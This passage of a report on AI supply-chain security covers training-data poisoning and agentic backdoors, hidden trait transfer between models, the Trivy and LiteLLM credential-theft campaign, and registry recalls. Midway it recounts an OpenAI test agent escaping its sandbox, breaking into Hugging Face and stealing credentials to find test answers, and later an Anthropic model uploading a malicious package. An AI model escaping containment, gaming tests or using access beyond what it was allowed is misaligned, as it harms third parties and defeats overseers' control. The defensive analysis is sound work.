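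The filters removed almost 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed about 93% of pages with ordinary comments, because they score the quality of whole pages and don't detect poison. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference, probably because two different pages with the same comment aren't duplicates. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures wouldn't help if the attacker owned the whole website.

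### Whether it survives post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, it shifted the models' preferences by about 20 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the shift.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a much more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was a type of folder name that a user might mention in an ordinary request. Given 32 tries at each triggered request, the model with 600 million weights issued the attacker's command at least once for 13.1% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7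 billion and 92.7% for the model with 4 billion. The agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean requests.

One study planted a general preference and the other planted a backdoor, which may explain their opposite results. Post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could weaken a general preference. It is unlikely to include the backdoor's trigger, so it may leave the backdoor intact.

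Neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a dangerous action. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. They also tested a version triggered by a rare string of characters. It worked on 20% of prompts with the full amount of poison, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, in a single training run. This is still a problem for defenders, because a filter that removed 99.5% of the poison would have left about 2,500 documents.

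### Testing the data on a small model

Developers can train a small model on a dataset and test its behavior before paying to train a large one. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, a test on the smallest model would have badly understated the danger to the largest. Even the largest model rarely issued the command right after pretraining, because it hadn't yet learned to work as an agent. A small test model therefore needs the same kind of post-training as the large one, and testers still have to find the trigger.

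*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that the damage poison did to a model's general performance depended on both the model's size and how far its training had progressed. The study did not plant backdoors.

### Filtering fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to examine closely, but filters can still miss poison that looks like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested three outlier filters and a language model that judged each example. Most setups found none of the 100. Outlier filters look for examples that differ from the rest, but the poisoned ones were relevant, well written and free of harmful content.

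Looking for patterns across many examples may work better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that does this, and reports that it suppressed various attacks in tests with 19 configurations. But the filter also removed harmless examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knew how it worked might be able to avoid it.

### Data written by another model

The insurance company might ask a language model to invent customer conversations for fine-tuning, since real ones contain private information. This gives an attacker another way to poison the training data, and reading the conversations may not reveal the poison.

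In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining output may then start naming cats as its favorite animal, although a person checking the data would see only numbers.

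The effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and up to 50.4% afterward. The figure fell to about 13% when the researchers left out the standing instructions the model had seen during fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small adapter.

More serious traits can pass between models too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring a backdoor and a tendency to hack, though this also depended heavily on the setup. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a trait can pass through scores alone. A student model trained on its own answers, which a judge model had scored, and picked up the judge's hidden preference. A filter that looked for suspicious text from the judge would have missed this, because the judge supplied only scores. Kim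 and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on a different model.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent subliminal transfer without making the student model worse at its task. The experiments created the hidden traits by giving one fairly small model special instructions, so they provide little evidence about deliberate attacks on other models.

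Using different models as teacher and student would prevent much of the original effect, but not a stronger version that Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a teacher write short answers to general questions while secretly favoring a target, such as the United Kingdom, and removed every visible reference to the target. Several unrelated models trained on the answers developed the same preference. Filters that caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset caught less than 6% of these answers, even when the language model doing the filtering was told the target and how the attack worked. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the effect but didn't reliably stop it.

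This attack needs much more control over the data than the one with 250 documents. In most tests, the attacker supplied the whole dataset, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. A company that combines data from several independent sources is therefore harder to attack this way. It also helps to record which model wrote each example and who gave that model its instructions, although the record is only as reliable as the supplier.

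Questioning the finished model can reveal some of these attacks. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged something odd in every test of a poisoned model and in 30% of tests of a clean one. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only when a trigger was present.

### Who can act at each point

Each party controls a different part of the route, and none of them can see all of it.

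| Party | What it can do | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Site owners | Moderate comments and renew domain names | Which datasets include their pages |
| Crawler operators | Choose which pages to copy and when | Whether a page's author is honest |
| Dataset publishers | Filter data, publish hashes and provide fixed copies | Later changes to pages they only list |
| Hosts such as Hugging Face | Remove a dataset or warn about it | What people do with copies they already have |
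| Model developers | Filter the data again, test it and decide what to train on | What a page contained before the crawler copied it |
| Deployers | Check the data they use for fine-tuning | The data behind the model they downloaded |

Reese and colleagues conclude that no single organization can fully vet the public datasets it relies on. TrojAI focused on finished models partly because a model's users often have little or no access to its training data.

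The insurance company can at least keep a fixed copy of its own fine-tuning data, with hashes and a record of where each conversation came from. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the company can remove that source's examples and fine-tune again from a clean copy of the original model.

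## Withdrawing a compromised component, warning users and cleaning up

When PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, the attacker had already stolen passwords and keys from machines with those versions installed. The owners of those machines still had to learn what had happened, cancel the stolen passwords and keys, and remove anything the malware had left behind. This work is divided among many organizations, and a mistake by one can lead to an attack on another.

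### Who can do each step

| Step | Who can do it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report | The registry, the maintainer or outside researchers | The attacker may control the maintainer's account |
| Block downloads | Every registry and mirror with a copy | Each has to act separately |
| Find affected machines | The companies that run them | The component may have arrived inside another one |
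| Warn users | The registry, the maintainer, security firms and public authorities | They often don't know who downloaded it |
| Replace exposed secrets | The owner of each secret | One missed secret can be enough for another attack |
| Rebuild | The companies that run the machines | Saved images and backups may contain the malware |

PyPI doesn't require a login to download packages, so it couldn't have emailed the insurance company about LiteLLM. The company would have had to hear the news some other way and then search its own systems.

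If a company finds a malicious version of a component in its chatbot, it has to treat every secret that the machine could read as stolen, including ones the chatbot never used, without waiting for proof that an attacker has used them. Replacing a secret can be disruptive, because every program that relies on the old one stops working until someone updates it. Companies therefore have a reason to replace secrets gradually, but this can give an attacker time to steal the new ones.

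### How one unfinished clean-up led to the next attack

Trivy is a free security scanner from Aqua Security. Many release pipelines run it automatically to look for known flaws, often on a machine that also holds the pipeline's secrets.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker takes a powerful GitHub token from Trivy's pipeline |
| March 1 | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but the attacker keeps some access |
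| March 19 | The attacker publishes a malicious version of Trivy |
| March 22 | The attacker publishes two more malicious versions on Docker Hub |
| March 23 | The attacker compromises tools from Checkmarx, another security company |
| March 24 | Malicious versions of LiteLLM appear on PyPI |
| March 27 | Malicious versions of telnyx appear on PyPI |

Aqua did not cancel all its old credentials at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the company as saying that replacing them took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

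Replacing a password before cancelling a stolen token can expose the new password. Suppose an attacker has a token that can read the insurance company's store of secrets. If the company puts a new database password in the store on Monday and cancels the token on Tuesday, the attacker can read the new password on Monday night. Cancelling the token first may stop the company's pipeline for a day, but it keeps the new password secret.

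It is less clear who took the first token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the February theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the March attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes a single attacker who kept access throughout. If SOCRadar is right, how the access passed from hackerbot-claw to TeamPCP still needs to be explained.

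On March 19, the attacker also altered the GitHub Actions that many pipelines use to run Trivy. Pipelines usually request an action by a version label, and the attacker moved 76 of the 77 labels on the main Trivy action to malicious code. Pipelines using those labels started running malware without anyone changing them. The malware stole secrets before running the normal scan, so the results looked right.

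According to Aqua, the Trivy team contained the attack about three hours after it began. But Aqua's own list of exposure times shows that people could still get the malicious action for another nine hours. Three days later the attacker returned, published malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's private code repositories public. Aqua's team noticed the new activity while onboarding an outside incident response firm.

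LiteLLM's pipeline used the scanner Trivy without pinning it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker Hub. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read all these credentials, even though the scanner didn't need any of them. The attacker then used the stolen PyPI token to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions directly.

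Other Trivy users had already reacted. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), dated March 20, reports that a small number of the foundation's projects used the Trivy action and that its staff had agreed to disable the action. Aqua published safe versions and advice the same day, four days before the attack on LiteLLM. If the attacker had already stolen LiteLLM's PyPI token by then, LiteLLM could have prevented the attack by replacing the token.

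Warnings took longer to reach some users, or came without much detail. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) told Docker Hub users on March 23 that images downloaded since March 19 might have exposed their secrets. Robert, who writes a technical blog, points out that Aqua's first warnings came quickly but useful detail took 13 days.

Removing Trivy wasn't always enough to clean a machine. On developers' own computers, the malicious version installed a second program that kept checking for new instructions from the attacker. Sonatype's researchers said of the similar LiteLLM malware that rebuilding from a known clean state may often be safest, according to Help Net Security.

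Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM's team cleaned up by replacing all the affected keys and related ones, changing the maintainers' accounts, deleting about 6,000 old code branches and pausing new releases. The team also hired Google's security firm Mandiant and checked the previous 20 versions for signs of tampering. But the October attack began with a key that LiteLLM had exposed in May and failed to revoke.

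### The stolen archive

In August 2026, several security firms analyzed data from the March attacks. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained. Most of the identifiable material came from pipelines, and Hudson Rock linked 118,829 captured pipeline runs to 2,488 corporate domains.

A domain in the archive is evidence that the malware copied data from a machine connected to that company, but not that the secrets still worked or that anyone used them. SOCRadar's list of organizations includes Volkswagen, with 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets. Another organization has 3,459 secrets, but they came from six files, so a high count may only mean that one machine stored a lot of them.

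An email domain can also point to the wrong company. One captured file contained the email address of a developer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to AdsWizz, a subsidiary. A warning sent to SiriusXM might not have reached the people who could replace the secrets.

Far fewer breaches have been confirmed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter Checkmarx's GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. Mercor, an AI company, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had brought unauthorized activity under control. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to a breach of a European Commission cloud account. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the account.

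The SANS Internet Storm Center also reported in April that attackers had stolen source code from Cisco in a breach linked to Trivy. The real number of breaches is probably higher than the number confirmed, since some companies may not have noticed or disclosed a break-in. But 2,488 is a count of possible exposures, so it would be a poor estimate of the number of breaches.

Many news reports called this the LiteLLM breach, which could mislead companies checking whether they were affected. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organizations and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared in the data before March 24. Their first exposure must have come from an earlier stage of the campaign, most likely Trivy. The first record, dated March 19, came 22 minutes after the attacker began altering Trivy's actions.

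A company that searched only for LiteLLM could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that it was safe. InfoStealers advises companies to look for the malicious LiteLLM versions and review their cloud logs from March 24 onward, but that start date is too late for most organizations in SOCRadar's records.

The FBI warned on July 2 that criminals were likely to use the stolen secrets long after the attack. By August, someone was offering some of the data for sale on Telegram, according to ZeroFox (2026). SOCRadar found Amazon cloud keys from 321 organizations and OpenAI keys from 157, but nobody has published how many still worked.

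Finding the owners is another problem. Hudson Rock says it has contacted affected companies and offers a search page where others can look up their domains. CloudSEK, which published a similar search page, would not tell The Hacker News whether it had warned the companies first.

Many files contain working passwords but no company name, email address or server name that would identify the owner. Hudson Rock's 118,829 linked captures equal only about 27% of the number of files, although some of the rest may be duplicates or contain nothing secret. The services that issued the keys could help. Amazon, for example, can tell which customer owns an Amazon key. A database password has no outside issuer, so its owner may never receive a warning.

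### Why removal is not a recall

A registry that removes a package usually has no record of who installed it, so it can't contact those users the way a carmaker can use registration records to contact the owners of a faulty car. It also has no control over copies on other servers. Companies in countries with slow connections to PyPI often use a nearby mirror. If the mirror copies new packages but not removals, its users can keep installing malware that PyPI has already deleted.

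*Cutting the Gordian Knot*, published in January 2026, counted malicious packages on six mirrors in China.

| Mirror | Malicious packages |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,225 |
| Douban | 1,219 |
| Tsinghua | 1,039 |
| BFSU | 1,034 |
| Huawei | 2 |
| Aliyun | 1 |

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* gives a total of more than 4,500, but this sum across mirrors probably counts many packages more than once. The Tencent and Douban figures are almost the same, as are the Tsinghua and BFSU figures. If each pair held the same packages, there would be between about 1,200 and 2,300 distinct packages.

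People had downloaded the leftover packages more than 200,000 times. After the researchers reported the packages, Tsinghua and Tencent confirmed the problem and removed them. Huawei and Aliyun had very few leftover packages, which suggests that a mirror can keep up with removals if its operators choose to. The researchers' main test on PyPI was in spring 2024, so the mirrors may be quite different now.

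A numbered advisory is the closest thing software has to a recall notice. The best-known numbers are CVEs, which identify publicly known security flaws. The Trivy attack is recorded as CVE-2026-33634, and on March 26 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Other organizations can copy the record into their own systems, as the security tracker for NixOS, a version of Linux, did.

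An advisory lists the affected versions, so a program can compare them with the versions a company has installed. By August 12, the Trivy record also listed LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The insurance company's scanner could then find either one in an old container image, even if nobody there remembered the attack. The scanner could not determine which secrets the malware had stolen or whether someone had replaced them.

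### Downloaded models and datasets

Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them, because the model doesn't need to contact Hugging Face to run. An insurance company's chatbot could therefore keep running on a backdoored model for years after Hugging Face removed it.

The company would also have to replace anything it had made from the model, including its fine-tuned version and the searchable index of policy documents, if the model had produced that index.

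A warning about a model is harder to match with installed copies than a warning about a package. The LiteLLM advisory only had to give two version numbers. A model warning would need file hashes, which don't match fine-tuned or quantized copies, and a dataset warning would need a list of the models trained on that dataset.

Some public databases assign identification numbers to AI problems. AVID's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) is one such entry, but it repeats the CVE description and concerns a security scanner. Security firms also publish bulletins about malicious models. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gave the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, as if it were a software flaw. The bulletin lists Hugging Face, web browsers and Discord as affected products, which would not help a program find the downloaded files on a company's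 computers.

Individual warnings exist, but a full recall system would also have to find derivatives of the compromised component and their users. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 proposal for machine-readable records of vulnerable models suggests that no such system was in general use.

### When the registry is the victim

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says the agent escaped from its isolated test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

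Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets to run code on the company's machines. The agent then stole credentials and used them to reach other systems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, it spent about two and a half days inside the network and gained administrative control of several groups of servers.

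Hugging Face first said that an AI system that reviews security alerts had connected several of them and flagged the break-in. The company's technical report of July 27 was more critical. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had raised alerts, but the system rated their severity too low and did not combine them into a clear picture while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts only near the end of the attack.

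Much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

The company then had to find out whether the agent had tampered with anything that other people download.

| What Hugging Face checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering |
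| Published packages and container images | They matched the expected hashes |
| Its own source code | The agent could make changes, but a review found no unauthorized ones |
| Customers' content | The agent had accessed five datasets, apparently connected to the test |

These findings come from the company that was attacked, and noze notes that no independent investigator had confirmed them when the July report came out. They are plausible, partly because the agent was looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model. An attacker with the same access to Hugging Face's source code could have tried to use it to spread malware.

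The investigation also shows how easily a company can miss stolen secrets. The agent had disguised the data it sent out, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the data. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it could have left an attacker with working credentials, as Aqua did.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked requests containing real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

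Hugging Face cut off the agent on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. It reported the attack to law enforcement, promised to contact affected customers directly and advised all users to replace their access tokens. It was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data at that point, and it did not know who was responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 27 report, which named the five datasets as the only customer content the agent had accessed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) recounts how Hugging Face continued to correct details after that, including the role of other companies' systems.

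OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attacker on July 21. It said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but did not say when. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19, about five days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

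OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and said it was notifying the services' owners. One of the models involved was an internal prototype. OpenAI shut it down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, which was possible because OpenAI had never released the model.

On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

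## Who does the checking now and what reason each party has to do it

On November 17, 2026, an attacker got malicious code into agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded a second, which PyPI removed in about eight minutes. PyPI had apparently blocked only the first version, since quarantining the whole project would have stopped new uploads. TechRadar estimates that people downloaded the two versions about 150 times.

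According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), three security companies caught the attack. None of them was responsible for the package, which Microsoft owned and PyPI distributed.

### Maintainers

A package's maintainers know what it should contain and when a new version is due, so they are well placed to recognize a release they didn't make. They can also cancel stolen tokens and withdraw the release. But checking takes time, which volunteer maintainers aren't paid for, and a missed attack mostly harms the people who install the package.

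Lohn describes an overworked volunteer who grew tired of maintaining Event-Stream, a package with two million downloads a week, and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer altered the package to steal Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. An unpaid maintainer who wants to quit has little reason to investigate the one person offering to take over.

Maintainers can also lose control without knowing it. In July 2025, four of them signed in to an attacker's copy of PyPI's login page, and the attacker published two malicious versions of the num2words package. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, writes that hours passed before anyone reported the two versions.

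Many maintainers don't use free protections. PyPI reports that in 2025, about 20% of file uploads came through Trusted Publishing, and 17% included an attestation, a signed statement about the file's origin. Maintainers have to set these up, but much of the benefit goes to users.

### PyPI's staff and money

Only PyPI's operators can see every upload to the registry and block any of them for all its users. But the registry is free, so the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, makes no money from downloads and doesn't have to pay when one harms a user. It does risk losing users' trust, and it relies on donors to fund the work that protects that trust.

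PyPI (2023) announced that Amazon's cloud business gave $144,000 for a year of security improvements, including PyPI's first safety and security engineer. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, now pays for that post and a second one that covers Python more broadly. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, funded an outside audit of PyPI's code, which PyPI (2026) reported in April.

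Anthropic is giving the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security but also for the foundation's general work, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* (2026). The gift paid for a third security post, which the foundation introduced in November in *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026). The foundation also says that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI is up 60% on the year before.

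Three people can't read every file uploaded to PyPI. Maintainers published more than 3.9 million files there in 2025. Spending one minute on each would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 people working full time for a year. PyPI's safety and support team also restored 2,221 accounts that year and handled more than 500 requests to take over project names.

### What Hugging Face scans, labels and removes

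Hugging Face checks more than PyPI does. Besides scanning files for malicious code, it looks for passwords that developers have published by mistake. It also displays results from Protect AI, JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025).

If a scanner rates a file unsafe, visitors to the repository see a warning, and Hugging Face then advises the repository's owner to remove it. This advice works when the owner is an honest developer who has made a mistake, but in an attack the owner is often the attacker.

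Protect AI quotes Hugging Face's documentation on pickle scanning: "It is your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". Hugging Face therefore supplies evidence and leaves the decision to users, who may know much less about model files.

Outsiders still find malicious models online. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were still online on November 27, when malspark published its findings. One outside firm can evidently scan the whole registry, but five is a poor estimate of how many malicious models the registry contains. Ali and Case found 41 among only 105,000 models because they looked for other kinds of attack.

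Hugging Face also has to decide what its rules forbid. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones online. These models aren't supply chain attacks, because they don't deceive the people who download them. But Hugging Face has to make decisions about both, and Stokel-Walker argues that its purchase by Nvidia makes consistent enforcement more important.

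### What "safe" loading guarantees

The toolkits that load models can also protect against attacks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used toolkits and five model-sharing sites. Hugging Face was the only site with active, documented security checks. PyTorch Hub, for example, runs code from a model's repository without scanning it.

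The researchers then looked for flaws in two loading methods whose developers promoted them as secure. One was the "safe mode" in Keras, a toolkit for building neural networks. The other was Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for models built with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both describe a model in JSON, a text format for data, instead of pickle.

The researchers found three flaws in each, and every one let a malicious model run code on the user's computer. JSON contains no code, but the loading software used the text to decide which Python functions to call. In Keras, an attacker could name a dangerous function as if it were part of the model. The developers then restricted which functions a file could name, but the researchers got around this by using Keras's own functions to turn off safe mode.

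Before Skops loads a file, the user has to approve any unfamiliar items in it. But in two of the flaws, the item the user saw was not the one the software used, so a careful user could have approved something harmless and still run the attacker's code.

The third Keras flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without a warning, when a user loaded a file in an older format. The researchers reported this to Google's open-source security team, which declined to fix it. The team said it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary, but that the Keras developers might disagree. The researchers then reported the flaw to the developers, who fixed it.

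The Keras and Skops developers have fixed all six flaws, but only people who update are protected. Some Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see whether its scanners would catch what the toolkits had missed.

| Test file | Scanners that raised an alarm | Label on Hugging Face |
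|---|---|---|
| First Keras flaw | Protect AI | Unsafe |
| Second Keras flaw | Protect AI | None, because JFrog's scan never finished |
| Third Keras flaw | JFrog | Unsafe |
| First Skops flaw | None | Safe |
| Second Skops flaw | None | Safe |
| Third Skops flaw | Protect AI and JFrog | Unsafe |
| Two harmless Keras models with custom code | Protect AI and JFrog | Unsafe |

None of the scanners supported Skops, so the "safe" label on two of the malicious files meant only that the scanners had found nothing. A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate. PickleScan missed the pickle file used for the third Skops flaw because its name ended in ".skops", but recognized it when the researchers changed the ending to ".pkl".

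Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people and analyzed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. They showed each person short programs that loaded a model and asked how comfortable they would feel running them.

| Program | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
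| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Safe mode blocks the easiest attack, so it is reasonable to feel more comfortable with it on. But more than 90% of the people who weren't security specialists no longer worried about malicious code at all. Also, 39 of the 53 said using a site with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

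The researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey also measured opinions about sample programs rather than what people do at work. Still, the change in the Keras answers is too large to be due to chance, and the two programs differed by only one setting.

### Security firms

Security firms can download and examine almost anything in a public registry, and some can also see attacks on their customers' machines. They can block a component for those customers but have to ask the registry to block it for everyone else. They do this work because it brings them sales and publicity. A firm that misses an attack may lose some reputation, but it owes nothing to victims who aren't its customers.

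This gives firms more reason to watch famous packages than obscure ones. Three firms analyzed the attack on Microsoft's package, while another campaign on PyPI ran for more than two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes eight malicious packages that an attacker released in four waves from September 25. None had more than a few hundred downloads by mid-November.

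The attacker had also designed the packages to defeat scanners. In each wave, the attacker split the harmful code between two packages from different accounts, and the code stayed encrypted unless the victim's program had already loaded a particular piece of software. A scanner that ran one package by itself detected nothing harmful.

The security firm Island published the details on December 2. It had reported the still-available packages to PyPI a day earlier and had not heard back. PyPI handles most reports within a day, so this was not a long wait, and most of the delay came before the report. Four of the eight packages were previously unknown, which shows that firms sometimes find attacks with very few victims.

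### Model developers, downstream developers and deployers

A model's developer can inspect the training data and test the weights before anyone else has them. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can also withdraw it from every user at once. But good tests for hidden behavior are expensive and can't prove that a model has none. Customers usually can't tell whether a developer ran these tests, so running them may bring in little extra business.

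A developer can also be the source of an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had caused security incidents during tests. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that in one incident the model uploaded a malicious package, mlflow-ui, to PyPI, and that an outsider identified the package. Anyone who might have installed it needed its name to check their machine.

Downstream developers, such as the insurance company's engineers, choose the components and decide when to update them. They have a strong reason to be careful because malicious packages often steal the developers' own passwords and keys. They can also limit the damage from an attack that nobody has detected. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions, deleting build machines after each job and blocking connections to unapproved addresses.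 These measures take staff time and slow down updates.

A deployer that buys a finished chatbot can watch how it behaves and switch it off, but often can't inspect its components. The deployer may lose business and face angry customers after an attack. The customers whose insurance claims leak can't do any of the checks, and often don't know the components exist.

The table shows which parties do which checks. "Does" means the party is known to do the check routinely, and "some" means there are documented examples of the party doing it. "Could" means the party has the necessary access, but there is little public evidence that it does the check.

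| Check | Maintainers | Registries | Security firms | Model developers | Downstream developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | Some | Could | Could | Some | Some | Could |
| Prove or verify origin | Some | Some | Could | Some | Could | Could |
| Scan packages | Could | Some | Does | Could | Some | No |
| Scan model files | Could | Some | Does | Could | Could | No |
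| Test weights for backdoors | No | Could | Could | Could | Could | No |
| Check training data for poison | No | Could | Could | Could | Could | No |
| Report an attack | Some | Some | Does | Some | Some | Could |
| Block downloads for everyone | Some | Does | No | Some | No | No |

Nobody is known to test weights or training data for attacks as a routine service to others. Researchers have built tools for testing both. Developers filter their training data for quality, but filtering for quality is different from looking for poisoned data.

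### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the whole group equally.

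Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three further barriers. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs but refuse liability for the harm those programs cause.

Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government, whereas the parties in an AI supply chain are separate organizations, often in different countries. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which one organization can't see what others in the chain are doing. The insurance company can ask its model's developer about training data, but it may have no contact with whoever collected the data.

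Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. Many thought the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were outside their power, ability or responsibility, and some believed the work belonged to the person before or after them in the chain. The interviews weren't about malware, but the same belief would explain why Nguyen and colleagues found so many programs that loaded flagged models without the available protections.

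The safe-mode setting that Keras ignored is a small example of responsibility spread across many parties. Users could assume the setting protected them, and the fix depended on researchers being willing to ask a second team after the first declined.

### When one good checker is enough

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian examines who does the work when several parties depend on the same system. He compares cases in which safety depends on the parties' total effort, on the best effort or on the weakest.

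Finding a malicious package depends mostly on the combined effort of everyone who checks it, or on the effort of whoever checks most thoroughly, because one warning can protect everyone. Suppose 100 companies use a package, and each would lose $10,000 in an attack. Inspection costs $100 an hour, and every 23 hours of it cuts the chance of missing an attack by 90%.

A company on its own would stop checking after about 23 hours. By then the chance of a miss is 10%, and another hour would lower it by just under one percentage point, which is worth slightly less to the company than the $100 the hour costs. The other 99 companies wouldn't check at all, because they would gain no more from an extra hour than the first company would.

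If the group paid for 69 hours of checking, the chance of a miss would fall to one in 1,000. The extra 46 hours would cost $4,600 and save the group about $99,000 on average, but no single company has a reason to pay for them.

In Varian's model, a party with much more to gain than the rest does the work, and the others rely on it. PyPI's funding fits this pattern, since Amazon and Anthropic, whose businesses depend heavily on Python, pay for checks that benefit everyone. The model also suggests that the amount of checking will match what the donors need, which may be less than what all users need together.

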